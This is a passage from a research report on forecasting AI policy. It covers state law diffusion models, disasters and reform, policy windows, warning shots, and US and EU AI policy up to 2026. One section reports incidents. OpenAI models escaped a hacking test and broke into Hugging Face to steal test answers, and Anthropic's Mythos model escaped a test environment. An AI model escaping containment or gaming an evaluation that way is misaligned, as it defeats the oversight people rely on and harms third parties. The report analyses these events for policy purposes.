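Connor and Clauset call this performance very good. The forecasts were centred near the right years, but they were vague. Spreading the probability evenly over any 13 years that included the right period would put 38 per cent on those same five years. More data also made the methamphetamine forecast worse, because 15 states passed their laws in a rush in late 2005, which could not be predicted from the slower pace of the first ten.

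### Scoring two open forecasts

Connor and Clauset also published forecasts for two laws that were still spreading in 2018. These forecasts are a better test because nobody could have adjusted the method to fit the outcomes.

Connor and Clauset's median date for national legalisation of recreational cannabis was 2023, whether they used the first five states to legalise it or all nine that had done so by July 2018. By November 2026, 24 states and Washington, D.C. had legalised it, according to Castro (2026), in *Where is marijuana legal?*, but it remained illegal under federal law. In April the Justice Department (2026) moved federally approved cannabis medicines and products under state medical licences to Schedule III, a less restrictive legal category, and opened a hearing on moving the rest. That hearing was still under way in November, when the Drug Enforcement Administration filed its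 last brief, as Angell (2026) reports in *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*. Even a full move to Schedule III would not legalise recreational sales. *A green wave*, a response to the November elections by the Marijuana Policy Project, a campaign group, describes the end of prohibition as a goal for the next few years.

The model gave national legalisation a probability of 42 per cent (from five states) or 36 per cent (from nine) by the end of 2022, and about 50 per cent by the end of 2023. Its Brier score on the 2023 question is about 0.25, no better than a coin toss. For the end of 2026 the probability was between 50 and 74 per cent, which gives a score between 0.25 and 0.55. The model put more than a quarter of the probability on dates after 2028, so the delay is not very surprising given its forecast.

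The other forecast concerned "stand your ground" laws, which let people use deadly force in self-defence without first trying to retreat. The median forecast date for a national law was 2025 using data from the first five states to adopt, and 2023 using data from all 25 that had adopted by 2018. In both versions, the most likely single year was 2018. No national law had passed by the end of 2023, and none appears to have passed since.

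That odd result exposes a flaw in the method. Because 25 states had already adopted the law, about half of the historical numbers the model could draw were below 25, so its draws often implied that national action was overdue. But adoptions had already exceeded those numbers without national action, so a forecaster should have drawn only from the higher ones.

A larger problem is that the timing model assumes national action will come. It draws all its numbers from the 81 policies that became national and none from the 89 that did not. The tests on same-sex marriage and methamphetamine couldn't reveal this because both policies had already become national. A crude correction is to multiply the probabilities by 0.48, the share of policies that became national. The forecast probability of national action on cannabis by the end of 2023 would then fall from 50 to 24 per cent, and its Brier score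 would improve from 0.25 to about 0.06.

Two forecasts that didn't come true on time aren't enough to discredit a method, and the correction is easy to suggest in hindsight. Still, forecasts made before the outcomes were known did worse than tests on past successes, as Northcott's warning about explaining known results would suggest.

### From neighbours to parties

Forecasting which state will adopt next has gone better, although the most useful predictor has changed. DellaVigna and Kim studied 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020, on subjects from education to guns. For each state, they identified the third of other states closest to it in geography, in population and economy, and in presidential voting, as well as the states whose governments the same party controlled.

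They then measured whether more of these similar states had adopted a policy than chance would explain. Suppose 16 states have adopted a policy and another state is deciding whether to do the same. If five of the 16 are among its 15 nearest states, about as many as chance would produce, the measure is close to 0. If ten are, it is close to 1. It approaches −1 if far fewer of the nearest states have adopted the policy than chance would produce. Because all the measures use this scale, DellaVigna and Kim could compare them in one event history model.

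From the 1950s to the 1990s, adoption by nearby states was the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law. Its coefficient has stayed much the same, at 0.36 in the 1970s and 0.42 in the 2010s. The coefficient for adoption by states that vote similarly rose from 0.07 in the 1980s to 0.48 in the 2010s. For states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers, adoption by states controlled by the same party became the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.64 in the 2010s.

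In recent years the average annual hazard has been about 5 per cent. For a state at that average, moving the geographic measure from 0 to 1 would raise the hazard to about 7 per cent, and moving the party measure from 0 to 1 would raise it to about 9 per cent. Moving the geographic, voting and party measures together would raise it to about 20 per cent. The state's chance of adopting within three years would then rise from 14 to 48 per cent. These figures describe the data DellaVigna and Kim used to fit the model, and they don't show that one state's adoption causes another's. But a difference that large would be useful for choosing among states.

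The rise of party control doesn't seem to reflect only what voters want. When DellaVigna and Kim added measures of voters' policy views and of migration between states, the coefficient for similar voting fell from 0.41 to 0.29, while the one for party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They also found that, since 1990, a party gaining full control of a state has raised the yearly chance of adopting a policy that suits the new majority by about 2 percentage points, compared with policies that suit its opponents. They found no such effect between 1950 and 1989.

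Party control can keep a state from adopting a law that most of its neighbours have. Most of Pennsylvania's neighbours have legalised recreational cannabis, but Castro reports that the Republican majority in the state Senate had been the main obstacle there. In November 2026 the Democrats won the Senate while keeping the House and the governorship, and they are preparing to legalise in 2027. Party control isn't the only factor, though, since Republican-leaning Alaska, Missouri, Montana and Ohio have already legalised.

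If the foundation relied on a model fitted to older laws, it would now choose the wrong states. DellaVigna and Kim simulated the spread of a policy that California introduces in 2000. With coefficients from the 1990s, the policy spread mainly through the West, and also to Florida and parts of the Northeast. With coefficients from the 2010s, it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while nearby Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. An advocate who passed a bill in California hoping Arizona would follow would have been relying on a pattern that had weakened.

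The change may also lower the ceiling of the S-shaped curve, because a law that appeals to only one party might stop at about half the states. Laws now spread faster at first, but DellaVigna and Kim found no increase in the share that reach more than 20 states within ten years. The table shows two logistic curves with the same starting point and growth rate (0.4) but ceilings of 50 and 25 states.

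| Years since first adoption | States, if the ceiling is 50 | States, if the ceiling is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 26 | 17 |
| 15 | 45 | 24 |

No one could distinguish the curves using only the first five years of adoption counts. Connor and Clauset set the ceiling at 50 adoptions for every policy, so their model can't represent a law that stops spreading halfway.

### The laws that never spread

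Researchers usually study policies that spread, because a policy with one adopter gives them almost nothing to analyse. Jordan tried to measure how much this choice distorts the results. He randomly sampled 50 of about 7,800 measures that went to a state-wide vote between 1902 and 2016, and counted how many states had pursued each one.

| States that pursued the measure | Number of measures |
|---|---|
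| 1 | 24 |
| 2 to 5 | 13 |
| 6 to 14 | 10 |
| 15 or more | 3 |

By contrast, Jordan cites a count by Andrew Karch and colleagues in which an average of 29.3 states adopted each of 23 policies that earlier diffusion research had covered. Some of the 24 single-state measures may have spread through legislatures or courts, which Jordan did not search, and some were too local to copy. Even so, the typical proposal seems to spread very little.

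Jordan then estimated how much each additional state pursuing a measure raised another state's chance of adopting it that year. The increase was 0.1 percentage points with all 50 measures and 0.2 points with only those that six or more states had pursued, so leaving out the failures doubled the apparent effect of learning. Dropping only the single-state measures made little difference.

The doubling is less dramatic than it sounds, because both figures are rounded and the underlying coefficients were not statistically different. In these models, the same proportional effect also produces a larger change in percentage points when adoption is more common, as it is bound to be among measures that spread. So the omission probably exaggerates a new law's chances more than it distorts which states are likely to copy it. DellaVigna and Kim's hazard of 5 per cent may also be too high, because they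 left out policies with fewer than five adopters.

### Estimating before a law has finished spreading

Advocates need forecasts early, when only a few states have acted, but early estimates are often unstable. In *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, Mallinson and Jansa (2025) studied 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted. They fitted an event history model to the first five or so adoptions of each policy, then refitted it each time more states adopted the policy.

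The estimated influence of neighbouring states changed substantially until about 20 states had adopted a policy, and occasionally switched between positive and negative. The estimate then stabilised for most policies, but its statistical significance often kept changing. For laws protecting the victims of sex crimes during trials, the influence of neighbours was not significant with 30 adopters, then became significant, lost significance at 40 and was significant again at 48. It was significant at any point for only 22 of the 83 policies.

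Mallinson and Jansa used the same general set of variables for every policy, so a specialist's model of one law might be more stable. Specialists have had the same problem, though. In 2018 Mallinson and a co-author found that medical cannabis laws spread between ideologically similar states, but the effect disappeared when they added later adoptions.

Part of the explanation may be that the first adopters have unusual resources or contacts, while later ones respond to public pressure or to what has become normal. Some published studies fit their models to eight or twelve early adopters, and those models may describe only states of that kind. The same problem is likely to arise with state AI laws, which researchers have already started modelling.

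Standard event history models assume that every state will eventually adopt a law. *Cure models* also estimate the probability that a state never will, which suits laws that one party rejects. Mallinson and Jansa think these models are most useful once adoption has levelled off, and warn that a state predicted never to adopt may still do so after a political change. By the time 20 states have acted or adoption has levelled off, advocates have lost much of their chance to influence the outcome.

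### Which states follow which?

Forecasters can make up for the shortage of early data by learning from other laws. *Persistent Policy Pathways* (Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke, 2014) uses the adoption dates of 187 policies to infer which states regularly follow which others. Its algorithm looks for a small set of links between states that explains the order in which they adopted many policies. For instance, if Oregon repeatedly adopts policies soon after California, and no other state better explains Oregon's timing, the algorithm adds a link from California to Oregon, making California one of Oregon's *sources*.

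The best-fitting network used the previous 35 years of adoptions and had 300 of the 2,450 possible links. Only 10 to 20 per cent of the links joined neighbouring states. Florida was among the most influential states in nearly every five-year period because other states followed it on policies that California and New York never adopted. Earlier lists of innovators had ranked it no higher than twelfth.

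Desmarais and colleagues checked the network by searching newspapers for reports of laws "modeled after" those of a particular state. States that the press described more often as models also had more followers in the network. The correlation was 0.70, or about 0.50 after an adjustment that reduces the weight of California and New York.

They then added the number of a state's sources that had already adopted a policy to five existing event history models. This raised the share of left-out cases predicted correctly by 1 to 3 percentage points in every model except the one for restaurant smoking bans. The gain is small but credible, because they used only earlier adoptions to infer each year's network. However, they left out one case at a time and fitted the models to all the others, including later ones, so the test isn't quite a forecast.

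A link in the network doesn't prove that one state influenced another. In a simulation, Desmarais and colleagues found that states with similar characteristics could appear to follow one another even when they acted separately. This is a minor problem for predicting who adopts next, but a serious one for an advocate who hopes that a win in one state will cause others. Using the network to forecast also assumes that past patterns persist. Its 35-year window ends in 2009 and consists largely of years when party control had little effect, so the network would need refitting on recent laws before anyone relied on it.

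### Who adopts next, and whether a law spreads at all

Separating these two forecasts lowers the chance of adoption the foundation should expect. In Jordan's sample, 13 of the 50 measures (26 per cent) reached six or more states. Suppose, very roughly, that a new law has the same chance of spreading that far, and that other states won't adopt it otherwise. A state with a 48 per cent chance of adopting within three years if the law spreads then has an overall chance of about 13 per cent. For an average state, the chance falls from 14 to about 4 per cent.

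The better-matched state is still more than three times as likely to adopt, so the ranking doesn't change. But a plan that seemed to have about an even chance of success is now unlikely to succeed, and the foundation might prefer a state where the law would be worth having even if no other state copied it.

Diffusion models are little help in predicting which state will act first. DellaVigna and Kim found that richer or more populous states were no more likely to introduce new policies, although more urban ones were. Since 1990, Republican-voting states have been more likely to start laws that later spread among Republican states, and Democratic-voting states more likely to start laws that spread among Democratic ones. A clear partisan slant in a bill therefore narrows the list of states likely to pass it first, but also suggests which states will refuse to follow.

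## Can the theories handle a risk that builds up without a single shock?

Policy process theories allow for gradual change. The coalition framework includes learning as one route to change, and budgets can grow in one direction for years. But many of the theorists' favourite examples start with a sudden event, such as an oil embargo or a poisonous medicine, and structural AI risk may never produce one. Shocks are poor predictors of reform, so the lack of one is a smaller problem for forecasting than the fact that structural AI risk may also lack the organised sides and stable government institutions that the theories assume.

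### Do disasters lead to better policy?

Many researchers expect governments to improve their policies after disasters such as floods, storms and earthquakes. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested this in 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. Under a 2005 international agreement, governments graded their own progress on 22 measures to reduce disaster risk from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each country's average grade for 2011–2015 with its average for 2007–2011. They then checked whether countries improved more if their disasters in 2007–2011 had been unusually frequent, deadly or costly by their own past standards.

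Countries with worse disasters did not improve more. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, whether disasters were compared with the previous 10, 20, 30 or 40 years. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses several times their 30-year averages, in Japan's case partly because of the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Chile's grade rose by 0.85, the second-largest rise in the study, while Japan's did not change. The largest rise, 1.55, was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

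The study has weaknesses. Officials graded their own governments, and the average grade rose by only about 0.2, so careless grading could hide a real effect. A government that reformed quickly after a disaster in 2008 would have started with a higher grade and so appeared to improve less. The grades also cover only national policy and measure progress on a checklist, which may miss a rare overhaul. The results are good evidence against a general tendency to reform after disasters but weaker evidence against occasional large reforms.

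Research on climate policy points the same way. Rowan (2022), in *Extreme weather and climate policy*, found that neither temperature shocks nor natural disasters between 1990 and 2018 led to reforms to limit climate change. According to a news report on the study, *Extreme weather events do not lead to policy change* (2022), Rowan looked for reforms in the three years after each event and found no sign of even fairly easy steps, such as funding emissions cuts.

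*The Impact of Climate Disasters on Climate Action* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2025) compares four countries that had an exceptional number of disasters in 1990, when storms hit Western Europe early in the year, with 12 that did not. Over the next ten years the four passed fewer laws to cut emissions, by about 0.3 laws per country. That is roughly one law in total, too small a difference to conclude that storms delay climate laws. Galanis and colleagues suggest, though they lacked the data to check, that governments may have turned to protection against the next storm, which brings quicker and more certain benefits.

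The null results have exceptions. The MIT Press Reader's *Do Extreme Weather Events Change Climate Policy?* describes a cross-national analysis by Lauri Peterson, who found little general effect but some strengthening of climate policy in well-functioning democracies. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) matched 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. Disasters had little effect overall. Costly disasters led to more measures against the same kind of disaster, but only in countries with stable politics and officials chosen on merit. Where disasters were more frequent, cities took fewer measures against other kinds, so a city that often floods may build flood defences but neglect heatwaves.

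### Attention changes more easily than policy

Thomas Birkland's research on *focusing events*, which are sudden, harmful events that draw attention to a problem, is more encouraging for the theories. *After Disaster* compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) reports that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field, and that they can lead interest groups to mobilise.

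Some of these events also changed policy. Outrage over the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over how to regulate oil spill clean-ups. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results, and Birkland points to its less tangible effects and to a dispute that was already highly polarised. This suggests that a disaster is more likely to change policy if the damage is easy to see and the two sides are not already entrenched. A forecaster could check both conditions before a legislature votes, but the claim still needs testing on new disasters.

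Birkland's findings are compatible with the null results because an issue can rise on the agenda without any change in policy. But shocks do not always increase attention either. Wappenhans, Valentim and colleagues (2024) found that political parties in nine European countries paid no more attention to environmental policy after extreme weather than before (*There is little evidence extreme weather events spur political action*).

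### Why case studies overstate the link

Nohrstedt and colleagues point out that most earlier research on disasters and reform consisted of single cases or small groups of cases. Researchers tend to write about disasters that seem to have changed something, which makes the link between disasters and reform look stronger than it is.

Suppose a disaster strikes in 80 of 100 five-year periods, and the chance of reform is 10 per cent with or without one. Eight reforms will follow a disaster and two will not. Someone who studies only the ten reforms will find that 80 per cent followed a disaster, even though the disasters made no difference. To discover that they made no difference, the researcher would also have to look at the 72 disasters that were not followed by reform and the 20 periods without a disaster.

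A close reading of the records won't necessarily show whether a disaster caused a reform, because advocates use disasters to argue for what they already wanted. They may mention a flood constantly in speeches and hearings even if the reform was coming anyway. According to *Theoretical perspectives on policy dynamics*, a chapter from a study of crises and Swedish counter-terrorism policy, Baumgartner and Jones call a focusing event an "attributed trigger", meaning that it comes to symbolise a problem that many people had already recognised.

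### Can anyone spot a policy window while it is open?

The idea of a policy window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who described policymaking as three separate streams. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) restates them as recognizing problems, developing proposals, and politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. A window opens when the streams come together for a while, and somebody has to be ready to push a proposal while it is open.

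People can easily forget a policy window that led to no change, or decide later that it was never open. The coalition framework has the same problem with "significant" shocks. A forecaster can't use either concept if we have to know whether policy changed before we can apply it.

People do announce policy windows before the outcome is known. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) stated that there was "currently a window" for evidence-based AI policy and that it might not stay open indefinitely. That may have been good advice, but the report gave no closing date and no probability that any particular bill would pass, so no later event could show that the statement was wrong.

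Researchers could score policy windows like other forecasts if observers recorded in advance when each one opens and closes and which proposals it should help. If 10 per cent of those proposals passed during the supposed windows and 5 per cent of similar ones passed at other times, the observers would know something useful, even though most windows led to no new policy.

Some of the conditions for policy change are visible in advance, including a finished proposal, a sponsor with authority and an approaching election. An election alone is a weak sign, since new presidents' first budgets contained no more jumps than their later ones. Nohrstedt, in *Advancing Comparative Policy Process Research*, suggests that change after a disruption is also less deliberate than the theories imply, because temporary groups of officials and others work out the lessons as they go. If that is right, mapping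 coalitions before a shock does little to predict who will shape the response.

### Where structural AI risk does not fit

The coalition framework needs a subsystem, and AI policy covers too many subjects to be a settled one. State lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that these bills covered subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI systems. People who work on deepfakes may never meet those who work on competition or defence, and structural risk involves all of these subjects.

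Structural risk also has no obvious culprit. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares self-driving cars with deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people. Uber suspended testing within nine days of its fatal crash in 2018. The deepfake industry showed no comparable restraint after new tools were released. The proposed explanation is that a few identifiable companies controlled the cars and had to worry about regulators and their reputations, whereas anonymous users made the deepfakes. The data include only three fatal crashes, and a company pausing its tests is different from a government passing a law. Still, the explanation suggests that structural risk will draw little response, because it arises from the choices of thousands of employers, customers and government agencies.

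Dramatic events may also be rare. Kingdon argued that disasters matter more in transport than in health because a plane crash kills hundreds of people at once, while medical errors harm patients one at a time. If AI slowly weakens people's influence, the harm will look more like medical errors. But *Theoretical perspectives on policy dynamics* notes that car crashes also kill a few people at a time and that epidemics can quickly reach the agenda. It proposes that governments respond when they are responsible for a hazard that people cannot control. If so, a gradual harm might get attention once the public held the government responsible for it.

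People may also find it hard to choose a side. An office worker may lose bargaining power because of AI, but also use AI every day to get home earlier and own shares in AI companies through a pension fund. A ministry may use AI to clear its backlog of claims and come to depend on one supplier. Coalitions form around shared beliefs, so people with mixed interests can still form them, but it is harder to agree on who is being harmed when the same people gain and lose. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) similarly observes that diffuse harms rarely produce organised parties.

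Finally, AI changes faster than the framework's usual timescale. Its founders thought researchers should follow a subsystem for a decade or more to see a policy adopted, carried out and revised. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several attacks, under a person's direction. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that by July 2026 the security company Sysdig had found an attacker that seemed to be fully automated. A coalition that agreed on rules for AI as a tool might split over AI that acts on its own.

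Politics doesn't necessarily speed up when technology does, though, because legislatures still have the same elections, committees and votes. For any one bill, "no change" may remain a good forecast while the problem grows.

### If AI changes government itself

The theories describe governments whose officials have limited attention and need other people's support. If AI changes either condition, past patterns may stop holding.

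Punctuated equilibrium theory assumes that attention is scarce. Software that reads every report and complaint could help officials notice small problems early, which should mean fewer neglected problems and fewer sudden corrections. But software could also write so many complaints that officials' attention becomes scarcer. If governments came to need people less, as predicted in the gradual disempowerment argument, public opinion and mobilised supporters would help a coalition less.

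Officials could also stop hearing about some problems. Gaikwad and colleagues read 49 AI governance documents from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. For the state's own AI systems, rules for tracking the systems were already in force. Agencies were instructed to notify people affected by AI, but those people had no enforceable right, and measures for challenging AI-influenced decisions were still advisory. A 2025 federal memorandum also dropped earlier requirements for notice and an opt-out, although it kept appeals and human oversight. People who don't know that AI influenced a decision have no reason to complain about the AI. In Jones and Baumgartner's equation, the signal that something needs attention would then be too weak, even if the problem were serious.

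These arguments are about what could happen, and none of the evidence discussed so far shows that AI has broken an old pattern of policymaking. Such patterns can also break without AI. For example, party control overtook geography as a predictor of which states adopt a law. Forecasters can guard against both AI-driven and other changes by scoring their predictions continuously and relying less on a pattern when predictions based on it become less accurate.

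### How far does the comparison with climate policy carry?

Policymakers have taken up other slow and diffuse problems, such as climate change, antibiotic resistance and financial instability. Climate change is a good comparison because researchers have studied both its disasters and decades of gradual policy change.

*Explaining Advocacy Coalition Change with Policy Feedback* (Schmid, Sewerin and Schmidt, 2019) traces the coalitions in German energy policy from 1983 to 2013 by mapping who took which positions in public debate. The coalitions supporting fossil fuels and nuclear power weakened, while the one supporting renewable energy grew and drew in more kinds of members. Schmid and colleagues attribute this to *policy feedback*, in which a policy's results alter the politics of the next policy.

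Feedback can work through resources or through beliefs. As policy helped wind and solar power spread, more firms and workers gained a stake in them, and lower costs made it easier to believe they could replace older technologies. The same two mechanisms can shrink a coalition when its members lose money or their technology starts to look like a mistake.

The coalition framework was right about some of this. German energy policy had recognisable coalitions with different beliefs, and Schmid and colleagues note that most of the few studies that follow coalitions over time find them stable, even through large shocks. But because the framework emphasises outside shocks, a forecaster using it would have watched for the next crisis, even though some of the most important changes came from earlier energy policy.

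Schmid and colleagues studied one country, which they picked as an extreme case to build a theory, so their study has the same weakness as a case study of a disaster that led to reform. They also assume, without testing it, that policy follows from the balance between coalitions. The period they studied includes the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, so shocks may have mattered too.

For structural AI risk, the most useful lesson is that a policy can create its own supporters, even without a disaster. A law requiring independent audits of AI systems would give auditors a reason to defend it, and a law that kept caseworkers in charge of welfare decisions would do the same for caseworkers.

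But AI differs from the German case, where an industry grew by replacing the technologies that caused the problem. The AI industry grows as AI spreads, so policy feedback seems more likely to strengthen the coalition for faster adoption. Scientists can also measure temperatures and emissions, whereas there is no agreed measure of how much influence people have lost to AI. And the changes in Germany took thirty years, a period in which AI could take over some of the work of the ministries responsible for responding to it.

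### Would a warning shot help?

People who work on AI risk often talk about *warning shots*, events that do limited harm but might convince governments of a much greater danger. Some expect a warning shot to bring about the policies they want. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, calls this expectation a fantasy of easy support and refuses to hope for the kind of disaster advocates are trying to prevent.

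*Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives a checklist for predicting whether an event would work as a warning shot. The event would have to happen early enough, be sudden and surprising, and make a strong impression. People would have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and a workable policy would have to be ready.

Few of the essay's examples pass this checklist easily. If someone used AI to start a pandemic, investigators might never establish AI's part in it, and governments might respond by using more AI to prepare for the next one. The essay concludes that there may be no warning shot that produces an adequate response. Structural risk does even worse, because people have time to get used to a gradual change and no single AI system is to blame. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* adds that humanity could pass a point of no return without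 noticing, so a warning might come too late.

A warning could also speed up a race to build powerful AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model of competing developers to show how. In a simplified version, a developer gains 10 by winning the race and nothing by losing, and there is a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that lowers everyone's payoff by 100, whoever wins. Winning is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and losing is worth −5, so winning is better by 10. If a warning shot convinces the developer that a disaster would lower payoffs by 200, winning is worth 0 and losing −10. Both outcomes look worse, but winning is still better by 10, so the developer has just as much reason to race.

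Now suppose the developer thinks its own AI has a 4 per cent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 6 per cent chance. The advantage of winning is 12 when the harm from a disaster is 100 and 14 when it is 200, so the warning shot gives the developer more reason to race.

This result depends on the developers having no way to stop together. A warning shot makes a joint halt more attractive, and according to the paper, a severe enough event could lead governments to impose liability, which would change the payoffs. But acceleration has a historical precedent. The Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed Americans in 1957 and set off a burst of spending on the space race, as described in the essay *Warning shots*.

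A different essay with the same main title, *Warning shots*, in the newsletter The Real AI, argues that political action does not require a catastrophe, because concern about AI is already growing, job losses could create political will, and smaller incidents can draw attention to the danger. The essay also objects to comparisons with past disasters, because politicians could usually wait for those disasters safely, while advanced AI could kill them too. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one. A reader replied that most people's beliefs about such things are emotional and change only when something feels real, though a vivid fictional scenario might be enough.

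Some evidence supports the claim that concern can grow without a disaster. In March, months before the year's most prominent AI incident, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans' views of AI were getting worse and that seven in ten expected it to reduce the number of jobs. Such concern may matter for policy, since sharp changes in public opinion sometimes precede budget jumps. The argument about politicians' own survival is less convincing as a forecast, because politicians would first have to believe that the danger is real, and the warning shot was supposed to produce that belief.

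### What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 led to

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to steal the test answers, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, written a few weeks later, examines why this incident got so much more attention than earlier ones that seemed just as alarming.

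| Date | Incident | Early response, by the essay's account |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Chinese state hackers automate most of several attacks with Claude | Front-page news, then one hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | An attacker uses Claude and ChatGPT to breach nine Mexican government agencies | Little reaction |
| April 2026 | Anthropic reports that its Mythos model escaped a test environment | Little reaction |
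| July 2026 | Sysdig reports a fully automated ransomware attacker | Little reaction |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Letters from members of Congress and 15 state attorneys general |

The amount of harm doesn't explain the difference. The Mexican attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of taxpayers and victims of domestic violence. The essay suggests that the Hugging Face incident made a better story and that OpenAI stressed its importance, while Anthropic mentioned the Mythos escape deep in a 244-page document. But Anthropic also publicised the Chinese attacks, and interest in those soon faded. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because it was proposed after the fact and rests on five incidents. Researchers could easily test it on the next ten by recording how each company announces the news before anyone knows how officials will respond.

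The official response to the Hugging Face incident was quick. By 23 July, House members had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) described separate inquiries by lawmakers. On 29 September, a legal group asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its AI agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing the next day. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause, but senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

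This fits Birkland's finding that focusing events change agendas. It is much weaker evidence that policy will change, because very few AI bills in Congress become law. A forecaster would probably give the shutdown bill better odds than most because of the attention, but neither the disaster studies nor these incidents show how much better.

The proposals also concerned the kind of harm that had just occurred. A power to shut down a dangerous model, or liability for the damage it does, would address accidents and misuse. Neither would do much about a government that gradually comes to rely on AI and needs its citizens less. Nohrstedt and colleagues found a similar pattern in cities, where frequent disasters led to fewer measures against other hazards. The small foundation could use the attention that follows an AI incident, but it might have to work against the tendency to legislate only for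 a repeat of that incident.

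## How well do the theories fit AI policy since 2022?

Most AI policy since 2022 fits the theories, but hardly anyone used them to make a forecast. Research on diffusion has done best. It had already found that party control matters more than it used to in the spread of state laws, and Democrats govern all three states that have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. The expectation that other governments would copy the European Union has done worst.

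An expectation counts as full evidence here only if someone published it before the outcome. The others were reconstructed in hindsight, so they count as weaker evidence.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| October 2023 | President Biden issues an executive order on AI safety |
| 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act, and Colorado passes a broad law against discrimination by AI |
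| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order |
| July 2025 | The Senate drops a ban on enforcing state AI laws |
| Late 2025 | California and New York pass laws on the most powerful models, and Trump issues an order against state AI laws |
| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its law |
| July 2026 | Illinois follows California and New York, and the EU postpones the AI Act's high-risk duties |
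| September 2026 | AI companies sign a voluntary accord with the White House |
| November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress |

### The coalitions of the Biden years

Nobody seems to have used the advocacy coalition framework to forecast American AI policy when ChatGPT came out. Müller-Perron (2025) and a co-author applied it to the Biden years in retrospect. They found two coalitions: libertarian "innovation regulationists", who wanted minimal regulation, and "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter controls. They conclude that the innovation regulationists succeeded in keeping regulation limited. That may be right, but it explains a result that was already known, since Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law.

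The framework's incumbency hypothesis is much older, so anyone could have applied it in 2023. It implies that the core of Biden's policy would survive until his coalition lost power. His October 2023 order aimed to test AI systems and reduce their risks before use. Trump revoked it after taking office in January 2025, which Bracewell's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* calls a marked shift in policy. The hypothesis fits, but people could predict this change without a theory. Around the time of the transition, the Washington Examiner published much the same forecast in the headline *Feds' approach to AI could change significantly in the next Trump administration*.

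It is also unclear which coalition lost power. If the innovation regulationists were already dominant under Biden, as Müller-Perron concludes, the order was revoked without a change of dominant coalition. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the real core of American policy was the absence of binding national rules, which never changed. The hypothesis fits either reading because nobody specified in advance which coalition was dominant or what the core was.

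The White House accord is a harder case. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Mitchell, 2026, *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations*). In September AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump. By December six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors before the end of the year (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). If this changed the policy core, the incumbency hypothesis is wrong, because the change happened under the same president and without pressure from any higher jurisdiction. A defender of the hypothesis could say that voluntary commitments are a secondary matter, or that the dominant coalition had already weakened, since David Sacks was no longer AI czar by April.

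Reports from 2026 describe alliances that differ from those of the Biden years. Mitchell writes that a "child-first" coalition and a movement of accelerationists, who want faster AI development, are competing to shape federal law. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside Conservative Coalitions Battling AI Policy* (2026) describes several conservative coalitions with different aims. In The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, the former White House strategist Steve Bannon calls the accelerationists by far the strongest on paper.

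These accounts come from journalists and advocates, so they can't show exactly who changed sides. They suggest that the dispute over how strict the rules should be continued while its participants changed, with some conservatives now wanting to restrain the industry that other conservatives support. This is roughly what one would expect from the work of Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, who in 2025 described the shifting coalitions of convenience that form around new issues. It fits less well with the older hypothesis that allies stay together for a decade, although four years is too short a period to test that.

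European evidence raises a different problem, which is how to identify allies. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analysed 505 submissions to a 2020 European Commission consultation. Every type of organisation supported some regulation, but businesses worried less about AI and wanted laxer rules than charities, unions and research institutes did. The gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. In a master's thesis on submissions to the same consultation, Lake (2026) found groups with shared beliefs that included both industry and civil society. Looking for allies by shared beliefs, as the framework recommends, would therefore produce a different list from looking by type of organisation.

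### How AI became partisan

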